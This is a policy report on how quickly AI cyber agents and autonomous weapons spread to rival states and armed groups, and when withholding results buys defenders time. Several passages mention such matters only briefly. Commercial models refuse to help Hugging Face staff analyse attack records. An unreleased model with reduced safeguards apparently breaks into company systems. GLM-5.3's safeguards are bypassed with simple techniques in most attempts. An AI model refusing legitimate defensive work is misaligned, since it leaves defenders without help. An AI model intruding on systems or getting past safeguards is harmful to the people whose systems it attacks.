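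| Routes open | Average time to acquisition | Average time to routine use |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.5 months | 23.5 months |
| Copying closed | 7.2 months | 25.2 months |
| Buying closed | 8.0 months | 26.0 months |
| Open parts closed | 10.3 months | 28.3 months |

Closing the open-parts route nearly doubles the time to acquisition, but it lengthens the total time to routine use by only about a fifth, because fielding still takes 18 months. A criminal gang with a software agent might need only one month of fielding. For the gang, closing the same route would lengthen the total from 6.5 months to 11.3, an increase of over 70 per cent. A control on acquisition therefore causes the largest proportional delay for actors that need little time for fielding.

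The greater the fastest route's lead over the others, the more it determines the time to acquisition. In the example, open parts would be the first route to succeed a little under half of the time. If that route took 3 months instead of 12, the average time to acquisition would fall to 2.3 months, and closing the copying route would add only about a week. Controls on slow routes barely delay acquisition while a much faster one stays open.

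### What the formula leaves out

A constant rate means that success is as likely in the first month as in any later one. In the example, this gives the government about a one-in-six chance of acquiring the weapon in its first month, which is far too high if every route involves real work. Adding a minimum time to each route would fix this. The formula's average is also a poor guide to any single case, since half of such governments would succeed within 3.8 months while one in ten would need more than a year.

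It is also doubtful that the routes are independent. They may compete for the same engineers, and a war or a round of sanctions could speed up or block all of them together. If the government can pursue only one route at a time and picks the fastest, it needs 12 months with open parts and 18 without, which brings the total time to routine use to 30 and 36 months. Closing the open-parts route again adds a fifth to the total, so that result doesn't depend much on whether the routes are independent, although the dates do.

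Rates also depend on effort, and in Commey's model each actor chooses to try harder when it values the capability more. A demonstration that frightens a government would therefore raise all its rates. A government that finds one route closed may also put more effort into the others, and in that case a forecast that holds the rates for those other routes fixed will overstate how much delay the closure causes.

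A single monthly chance of success does not describe gradual improvement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader knows. In his illustrative numbers, it absorbs about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Absorption alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never close it, because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks. A follower that starts six months behind and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

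Growth in computing power, by contrast, shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. If both sides paused and the follower secretly resumed two years later, it would catch up in only 5.7 months under Gan's model, because its stock of chips would have grown. These numbers come from a scenario and nobody has measured them. Constant rates fit events that either happen or don't, such as a sale, a theft or the release of a model's parameters, while Gan's approach fits a laboratory working its way up to a rival's level.

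### Which past technology does autonomy resemble?

A forecaster has to choose which records to take the formula's numbers from. No single earlier technology matches autonomy on every feature.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Large armed drones | Cheap autonomous drones | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None comparable | None comparable | None, but training takes a great deal of computing power |
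| Factories | Large and specialised | An aircraft industry, unless the country buys | Workshops at first, mass production later | Data centres |
| Tacit knowledge | A lot, mostly in workshops | A lot, in design, flying and maintenance | Some, including how to collect battlefield data | Some, which money can partly replace |
| Software that copies freely | Almost none | A small part of the value | The targeting program, but not the drone | Nearly everything, once someone publishes the parameters |
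| Sellers | None for finished weapons | Several, chiefly Turkey and China | Many for parts, fewer for whole weapons | Companies that sell access or give models away |
| Organisational change | Little for a first bomb | Bases, crews and maintenance | New units and schools, if used in large numbers | Little for a gang, more for an army |

Nuclear weapons are the worst match. Most countries' projects were slow because they needed nuclear material, factories and the management of a very large organisation, none of which a software agent needs once it exists. Nuclear history is still useful for the learning period, because it shows how long governments can know that something is possible without wanting it enough to start.

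An autonomous drone's targeting program can spread like an AI model, while its airframe, motors and explosives spread like those of any other drone. Commey similarly notes that anyone in the world can copy a model's parameters and nobody can easily recall them, whereas drones need production, logistics, operators and maintenance. So a free targeting program would help a country that already has a drone force far more than one that doesn't.

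Horowitz (2018) thought AI was more like the combustion engine or electricity, which enable many other technologies, than like any specific weapon. Electricity reached factories, homes and railways at different times, and AI will presumably reach code-breaking, logistics and targeting at different times too, so a forecast should not assume a single lag.

Broad civilian technologies have spread slowly on average. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites an average adoption lag of 44 years, which the economists Comin and Mestieri found across many countries and technologies. That average includes countries with little money for the technology and no urgent reason to want it, so it would be a bad forecast for a government at war. It is a more sensible starting point for estimating how long autonomy might take to become common everywhere.

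*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) found that products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster, though the link weakened in the later stages of their spread. AI has improved very quickly, so this finding supports forecasting short lags to early adoption, but it is weaker evidence of how long the last adopters will take.

### Do military inventions spread more slowly?

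A forecaster who uses civilian records might add time for secrecy, export controls and slow government contracts. Most scholars have assumed that these delay the spread of military technology. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, tested that assumption with patents.

The study covered the 35 organisations that filed the most military patents, such as Raytheon, Boeing and the US Navy. It included 17,735 of their inventions from 2006 to 2010, of which 2,112 were military. Comparing military and civilian inventions from the same organisations removes some of the differences between defence firms and everyone else. The study measured diffusion by how often later patents cited each invention, and adjusted for how broad the invention was, how crowded its field was and how many countries its owner had filed in. Inventions were cited about 2.3 times on average, and 43 per cent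 were never cited.

Military patents received about 3 per cent fewer citations than comparable civilian ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data are consistent with anything from roughly 11 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. When Schmid left out American patents, the shortfall grew to about 10 per cent but was still not statistically significant. He also found no significant difference between military patents owned by government agencies and those owned by firms.

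Schmid accepts that secrecy and export controls impede the flow of knowledge, but he suggests that inventions with many uses may spread despite these barriers. He draws on the economist Vernon Ruttan, who traced the military funding behind several such technologies, including computers, semiconductors and the internet.

The study is good evidence against adding a large automatic delay for military know-how, but it leaves out the inventions for which secrecy matters most, because those a government keeps secret don't appear among published patents. A citation also shows only that a later inventor's patent drew on or resembled the idea, not that another country built or fielded the weapon. The result therefore applies to how ideas reach other inventors, and the acquisition and fielding periods need separate evidence.

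### Ranges for three kinds of follower

The ranges below are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, not outputs of the formula. They count from the first convincing public demonstration and assume that the follower makes a serious attempt. Each should contain the true figure about two times in three. "Major power" means a country such as the United States or China, with leading AI developers and a large arms industry. "Middle power" means a country with capable armed forces that buys much of its advanced equipment abroad. "Armed group" includes criminal gangs. The software agent can break into a company network unaided, and the weapon is a drone that searches an area and picks its own target.

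| Follower | Agent: first working version | Agent: routine use | Weapon: first working version | Weapon: routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | 0 to 12 months | 6 months to 3 years | 0 to 3 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Middle power | 5 to 18 months | 1 to 4 years | 1 to 5 years | 3 to 8 years |
| Armed group | 6 to 24 months | 9 months to 3 years | 3 to 10 years | 5 years or more, if ever |

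The lower limit for a major power is zero because its laboratories may already be close to the capability, as OpenAI was when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The upper limit allows for laboratories that are the usual few months behind and for a sudden jump by the leader. Routine use takes longer because armies and agencies have to approve, test and trust the software. Steckler's examples suggest that these steps can easily take a year or two in the United States, even when the software is ready.

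Middle powers and armed groups have similar ranges for software because many of them will be waiting for the same open-weight models to be released. Measured lags for these models mostly fall between three and ten months. An armed group then needs someone who can set up the model and pay for the chips, so its range is slightly longer. But it has much less to reorganise afterwards, so it may reach routine use sooner than a middle power's army.

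The gap between followers is wider for physical weapons. Russia appears to have fielded a drone in 2025 that picks its own targets. Even in wartime it took about three years to turn improvised drone training into a permanent organisation, so a major power at peace would be quick if it reached routine use in two. For a middle power, the range assumes either a willing seller or good engineers. Sweden's Scaleout needed about four years. A country with neither a seller nor the engineers could take a decade or fail, as India and Indonesia did with larger armed drones.

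The range for armed groups is the least certain. Islamic State was bombing from shop-bought quadcopters about four years after the first popular model went on sale, but a group with a government sponsor could be much quicker, as the Houthis were in getting the Shahed from Iran. It is also hard to predict which groups will adapt well. Horowitz measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, on the theory that young groups have fewer fixed habits, while his critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size was the better measure. Forecasters would worry about different groups depending on which measure they used.

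These ranges apply only to followers that try. A better way to forecast how many will have a capability by a given date is to use the hazard rate, the chance of acquiring it in a given year, for everyone who lacks it. At the 2.5 to 5 per cent a year that Drone Wars UK's lists imply, between 17 and 32 of the roughly 141 states still without armed drones will have them by late 2031. New sellers or a major war could push the number above that range. No comparable list exists for drones that choose their own targets, so nobody can do the same calculation for them yet.

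### How earlier forecasts missed

A forecasting method can be tested on past records. By 1970, the nuclear projects launched so far had succeeded at a rate of about 13 per cent a year. A forecast based on that rate would have expected later projects to take under eight years on average. Of the ten later projects, only South Africa's was that quick, and six of the others gave up. The forecast would have failed because the kind of country starting nuclear projects had changed.

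More elaborate models have had trouble too. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divided the path to a bomb into stages and used hazard models to study them. PNNL, an American government laboratory, later built its own models and checked them by "back-casting", which means predicting each country's status in a past year from that year's data and comparing the result with Singh and Way's classification. The laboratory acknowledged that its final models were not perfectly calibrated. Few countries are at any stage of getting a bomb in a given year, so there is little data for calibration.

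Nuclear forecasts mostly gave too late a date for the first Soviet bomb and too early a date for the countries that followed. Many of these errors arose because people tend to underestimate how fast a rich or ruthless government can move once it decides to build a bomb, and to overestimate how many other governments will decide to. Drones only partly fit this pattern, because Gilli and Gilli expected them to spread less than they did.

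In AI, forecasts of when a capability will first appear have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. The surveyed researchers expected the full automation of labour 69 years after that. Forecasts that shift this much are weak evidence about dates, but the gap between the two answers shows that experts expect use to trail far behind capability.

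A recent forecast of when open models would catch up is easier to check. On 4 June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that gap implied an equivalent open model between early September and early November. GLM-5.3 became downloadable shortly before that period began. If it matched Mythos Preview, as Lambert believes, open models caught up slightly sooner than forecast. If it fell a little short of the American models, as Axios (2026) judged when Z.ai announced it, open models were at least a month later than forecast, since no other had clearly caught up by early December.

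The consequences of the spread are harder to forecast than its date. Before Mythos Preview had any open rival, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In early autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had released it openly in April. A burst of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Neither forecast has clearly failed. The flaws don't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible, and much of the damage from a new tool may come well after its release.

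AISI warned that the cyber lag it measured in July did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. A lag measured during steady progress can be wrong just after a jump, when people most want to rely on it.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should treat such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. They also recommend naming in advance the events that should prompt a rethink. One of their examples is an AI system that can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects", and a system has arguably now done so.

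### Are the lags getting shorter?

The evidence shows different trends. Nuclear projects took longer over time, while armed drones spread faster once China and Turkey began selling them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap between open and closed AI models had narrowed to between four and eight months over two years, but other measurements suggest that the gap has widened since early 2025.

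Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies now reach other countries sooner after they are invented, but may take longer to spread widely within a country. Both impressions could therefore be right, since acquisition may be speeding up while fielding is not.

AI that writes software could shorten acquisition further, because much of the work of copying an autonomous system is programming. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, built with the evaluation organisation METR, tests a similar skill. A model gets documentation, some example inputs and a finished program that it can run without seeing the code. Without internet access, it has to write a new program that gives exactly the same outputs, including on hidden tests.

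Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The copy passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the model roughly 6 to 50 times faster. In the largest runs, a model worked unaided for up to 19 days, for $2,600.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the test with 56 per cent and that every model failed on the hardest programs. The test's creators, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026), say the leading models would have scored about 30 per cent a year earlier. Most of the original programs are public, so the models may have seen them during training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains the results, because models copied some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on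 some they did remember, but it can't rule out some effect.

The test is also easier than most real copying. A rival who watches a video of a drone attack can't run the drone's software repeatedly to see how it responds. A rival with customer access to an AI model can do something similar, which is why distillation works. Coding ability should therefore speed up copying more for software that people can use than for software they can only watch.

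Attacks on unpatched software give a second measurement, since a published fix works like a small public demonstration. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws with published fixes. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser. One of the models, Mythos Preview, produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The researchers work for Anthropic and tested one component of the browser in isolation, which is easier than attacking a real user. They note that finding targets, reaching them and avoiding detection still take time.

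If AI halved the average time on all three routes in the invented example, acquisition would take 2.8 months instead of 5.5. The government that needs 18 months of fielding would reach routine use in 20.8 months instead of 23.5, only about 12 per cent sooner. The gang that needs one month of fielding would get there in 3.8 months instead of 6.5, about 42 per cent sooner.

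## When does withholding a result buy useful time?

The faster others can copy a result, the less there is to gain from keeping it secret. Withholding delays outsiders only until someone else discovers, buys or steals the same thing, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it, for example to repair software that the result would help criminals attack. The value of withholding therefore depends on how much longer outsiders wait than they otherwise would, and on what defenders finish in that extra time.

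### The physicists' silence

Physicists had to decide whether to withhold results in early 1939, after they learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working in New York, asked American, British and French physicists not to publish measurements of these neutrons. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris declined, partly because word of similar American results was already out. In April the team published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. Within days, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen wrote to the German government about the possible uses of uranium.

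Withholding Joliot's result would probably not have delayed others much. Two teams in New York made the same measurement that spring, and any good laboratory with some uranium could repeat it.

Secrecy was more effective in 1940 than in 1939. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi's team in New York found that graphite would work if it was pure enough, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, almost certainly because his samples were impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, nearly all of which came from one plant in Norway that saboteurs and bombers attacked. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

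It is hard to say how much of that failure the silence caused. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities were the problem, but the army apparently decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much. A published American result would have shown that the expense was worth it. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial-scale bomb project, and a reactor would have been only the first step in one. The silence may well have kept Germany from building a reactor, but Germany probably would not have built a bomb even if the Americans had published.

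Withholding results can also alert rivals to secret work. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed from foreign journals that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on it in secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### Two delayed AI papers

AI laboratories have held results back too. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months. Gopher stayed secret for a year, but writing the paper would have taken some of that time anyway. He thinks both companies were partly trying to delay wide access to a powerful model, and that both delays probably slowed others down.

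How much the GPT-3 delay could achieve depends on how soon someone else would have found the same thing. Cottier estimated about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. If the chance of discovery was the same every month and the average wait was six months, there was about an even chance that nobody else would get there during a four-month delay. That chance would be 2 per cent with an average wait of one month and 80 per cent with 18 months.

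What a laboratory withholds also matters. OpenAI kept GPT-3's code and parameters private but published the insight that much larger models work much better, which Google and DeepMind had been missing. Withholding the code mostly hurt weaker groups. Cottier guesses that it delayed Meta's replica by two weeks and EleutherAI's attempt by two months. Of the five kinds of material he lists, he ranks insights as the most harmful to publish and training code as the least, so OpenAI withheld the wrong things if it wanted to slow its strongest rivals.

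### Who gains from a publication

Researchers had already argued about withholding results over GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version for 264 days, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Before OpenAI released that version, two master's students at Brown University published their own replica to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

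Many critics of OpenAI borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw about a month after warning its maker. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that these arguments carry over to AI and set out the conditions that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

| Question | Publication favours defenders if | Publication favours attackers if |
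|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | They would soon find it or get it from each other | They have no other source |
| Can attackers use it? | They would need a lot of extra skill and money | The publication contains nearly everything they need |
| Do defenders already know of the danger? | No, so the publication alerts them | Yes, so the warning adds nothing |
| Is there a good defence? | A small change removes the weakness | The weakness is fundamental, or the attack overwhelms any defence |
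| Can the defence reach everyone at risk? | One organisation can install it for all | Many people must each pay for it |

Withholding a software flaw can buy useful time because makers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. In biology, a paper that helped someone make a dangerous virus would help defenders little if nobody could make a vaccine. In 2020 there was also no cheap, effective defence against drone attacks on airports and oil facilities.

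Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A research paper on an intrusion agent would mainly help competent engineers, while a downloadable agent would also help people who could never have built one from the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside the popular argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what choice they would like the whole field to make. If three laboratories each expect another to publish within weeks, all three will publish, even if each would have preferred that they all wait. This is a good reason to agree on a common rule. But a single laboratory estimating how much time it would gain by withholding a result has to account for its rivals' likely publications,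 because outsiders will be able to read them.

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security. Autonomous targeting fits their conclusion, since nobody can send out an update that protects every vehicle from a drone. A model that finds software flaws is a mixed case, because developers can fix each flaw but have no fix for the general ability to find them.

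### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey models how long different groups would wait if a developer kept a model private. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, organised criminals and rich competitors, can steal the model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. The many defenders whom a developer would be unlikely to choose as partners, such as small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software, often have none of those options.

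In the baseline, adversaries get an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. These values are illustrative, not measured. If each group acquires substitutes at a constant rate, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have one after a year of restriction. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to everyone, so the restriction would leave 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders with neither the model nor an adequate substitute at that point.

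There can still be good reason to withhold a result. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and almost no way round a restriction, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. In one of Commey's examples, defenders also find substitutes much faster than the adversary does, and a release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary's capability as to the defenders'.

If adversaries waited half a year on average for a substitute, roughly the measured lag of open-weight cyber models, 86 per cent of them would have one after a year. The wait is that short largely because anyone, including defenders, can download open-weight models. The restriction would therefore put defenders at a disadvantage only if they were slower to get a downloaded model working. Commey's model treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, so it can't represent a release that reaches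 both on the same day.

### Four release policies

The model then compares four policies. A developer can keep access under its own control, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the parameters, publish them immediately with safeguards such as training the AI to refuse harmful requests, or publish them immediately with almost no safeguards. Skilled users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded AI model, but less skilled users may be unable to.

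Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time, and a less negative score is better. Commey also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, then repeated the comparison with narrower and wider ranges for those assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score | How often it is best, main ranges | How often it is best, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
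| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Immediate release with few safeguards | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

The defender-first window performs best in the model's baseline case, with a head start of 1.72 years. That is close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. The window also performs only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards.

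The best policy depends heavily on the assumptions. In the narrow ranges, controlled access is best only 8 per cent of the time, a quarter as often as in the wide ones. It is best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic attackers do little harm and in 38 per cent when they do a lot. The speed of sophisticated adversaries has a smaller effect: controlled access is best in 25 per cent of cases when they are slow and 13 per cent when they are fast. An argument for release based only on how quickly foreign governments will catch up therefore leaves out the harm done by opportunistic attackers, which matters more in this model.

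These percentages show how the model behaves and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long adversaries take and how much harm newly equipped amateurs would do.

### Can defenders finish in time?

A defender-first window works only if defenders have their protection in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model the chance of this is:

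chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × T))

Here d is the defenders' deployment rate per year, a is the adversaries' acquisition rate per year, and T is the length of the window in years. In the baseline, d is 2.5, so defenders need 4.8 months on average to deploy. The table gives the baseline result, followed by results for an average adversary wait of half a year and for faster and slower defenders.

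| Adversary's average wait | Defender's average time | Chance with a 3-month window | Chance with a 6-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 years (baseline) | 4.8 months (baseline) | 42% | 60% |
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 38% | 50% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 83% | 86% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 18% | 26% |

Halving the time the adversary takes to arrive barely changes the result for a three-month window, because the window usually closes first. The defender's speed matters far more. A defender who needs one month does well with either a three-month or a six-month window, while one who needs a year will probably fail with both. Doubling the window raises the slow defender's chance of success by only eight percentage points.

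The formula is somewhat too pessimistic about AI models, because it assumes some adversaries succeed in the first few days. If every adversary waited exactly six months, a typical defender would have a 46 per cent chance in a three-month window and a 71 per cent chance in a six-month one. Real waits probably fall between these two patterns.

If no public release ends the window, the defender's chance of being ready first is the adversary's average wait divided by the sum of both sides' average waits. Suppose an armed group needs an average of five years to get a drone that picks its own targets, and a country needs an average of five years to protect its airports and power stations against one. The country has an even chance, the same as a software defender who needs six months against an adversary who needs six months. A longer lag improves the defender's chance only if the defence doesn't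 take proportionally longer too.

### Five months with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start until a rival ended it. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models of similar ability had arrived, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to the hosting company Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If that counts as a match, the head start lasted just under five months. Anthropic had forecast that many companies would need 6 to 12 months to reach similar ability, but Z.ai released its model less than three months after that forecast.

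Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Willison quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that a single release that month fixed 271 flaws found in the first evaluation with the model. Holley concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

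Firefox is close to the best case for using the time that withholding buys, because it has a professional security team and its users get updates over the internet. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the team's improved methods for steering the models and filtering out false alarms as much as the model itself. Other organisations would need time to learn such methods, even if they got the same model on the same day.

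The number of flaws that Anthropic's partners found doesn't show how many the owners had repaired by the time GLM-5.3 came out. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-found flaws and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times. Without those, nobody can calculate how much protection the five months provided.

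### A fix can help attackers too

Publishing a software fix also points attackers to the flaw. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who have not yet installed it. In May it released a small sample of the reports early because it thought other software makers urgently needed to see them.

Keeping the reports private helps less if an attacker's AI model can work from the fix alone, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos had done the same with Windows, but only Anthropic and its partners could use the model then.

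By October, a downloadable model could also turn a published Firefox fix into a working exploit before users received the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's tests on six Firefox releases, reports that GLM-5.3's quickest success took 12 hours and that no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

Each attack on Firefox cost $1,000, but an amateur could not necessarily have produced one for that amount. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, though they think better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

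The researchers advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that is much longer than 12 hours. Hiding fixes also has a drawback for open-source projects, which depend on outsiders reading their code. The researchers followed a version of their own advice when they told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw they had found. Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October, and Epoch AI published the report two days later.

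Defenders gain more by publishing and installing fixes early in the window than by saving them for the end. When Mozilla published a fix in April, users had months to update before a downloadable model could exploit the flaw, but when it published one in October, they had a day or two at most.

### For openness, and for restriction

Advocates of openness can point out that if a hostile government already has an equivalent model, keeping a new one private does not weaken that government but denies a tool to the local defenders the restriction is meant to protect.

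An AI model can do damage even if its developer has not released it. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers. OpenAI's investigation traced the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

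Advocates also cite the lack of visible disaster. As Lambert argued at the time, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after it became available to download.

The Hugging Face case supports giving defenders reliable access, which doesn't require giving it to everyone. Commey suggests that organisations keep a vetted model on their own servers for emergencies, or that providers offer a special mode for identified responders. The lack of attributed attacks after only about a month is also weak evidence, since victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Lambert himself was less confident by the end of October. Above all, the argument about well-equipped adversaries doesn't apply to amateurs, who may have no way to get the capability except a free download.

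The case for restriction rests on those amateurs and on the fact that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, whereas a developer that waits can still release later. Safeguards on a downloadable model may not help much. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues' experience is consistent with their result. A few months can be enough for a capable defender to fix more than a year's worth of flaws, as happened with Firefox.

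But organisations that the developer leaves out benefit from a window only indirectly, when they use software that a partner has repaired. Commey also points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company may restrict a model for longer than the public interest requires. A company may also release a model too early, when giving it away attracts customers and its misuse harms other people.

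## What publication norms exist for dangerous AI capabilities, and do they fit the evidence?

If each company decides alone when to release a model, some will restrict theirs for longer than the public needs and others will release too early. Publication norms, which are shared expectations about what to release, when and to whom, could make these decisions depend less on one company's interests. AI developers have several such norms, nearly all voluntary, that differ mainly in which parts of a result to withhold.

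### What a developer can hold back

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, points out that a developer can release the parts of a machine-learning result separately. The table lists six parts.

| Part | What a follower gains | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of success | Confidence that the goal is achievable, and an argument for funding | Capable organisations that doubted it |
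| The scores | A target to beat, and a guide to which model is best | Rival developers, and attackers choosing a tool |
| The method | Fewer dead ends and lower computing costs | Rival developers |
| The code | Less engineering work | Smaller research groups |
| The parameters, often called weights | The capability itself, given enough computers | People who can run a model but couldn't train one |
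| Access through the developer's servers | Use of the capability, within the developer's limits | Amateurs, and rivals that want to distil the model |

A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't take back a paper or a downloaded model. Developers can also release training data, which matters most for drones because battlefield images are so hard to collect.

Developers can also choose the audience and timing of a release. The Partnership on AI's options include waiting until safeguards are ready, releasing weaker versions first, waiting for a trigger such as another group getting close to the same result, and announcing a release date in advance. Announcing the date makes it harder for a company to prolong a safety delay for commercial reasons.

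Researchers who delay publication also risk losing credit for a discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests that they post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the finished paper. The hash doesn't reveal the paper's contents, but they can later use it to prove that they had the paper when they posted the hash.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

Computer scientists were debating publication norms before OpenAI had anything it considered dangerous to release. In 2018, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported a proposal, co-written by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, that researchers publish potentially harmful work but discuss how to limit the harm. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, thought that researchers should withhold some results in rare cases. Scharre's test for withholding a harmful finding was whether it is hard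 to discover but easy to reproduce.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 the following February. It published the method, the scores and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

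GPT-2 met only half of Scharre's test, because it was easy to reproduce but not hard to discover. OpenAI's published method was mostly to train a larger model on more text. The two Brown University students released their replica in August, about six months after the announcement, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could download it, so OpenAI's restriction on the full model delayed access by about six months, even though OpenAI kept the restriction for nine. The announcement also attracted far more attention than an ordinary paper on language models, so it may have sped up learning even as the restriction slowed acquisition.

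### The flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. In December, an American biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

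The plan required a way to give those details to flu researchers and health officials who needed them, but nobody had one ready. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board then reviewed revised versions and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

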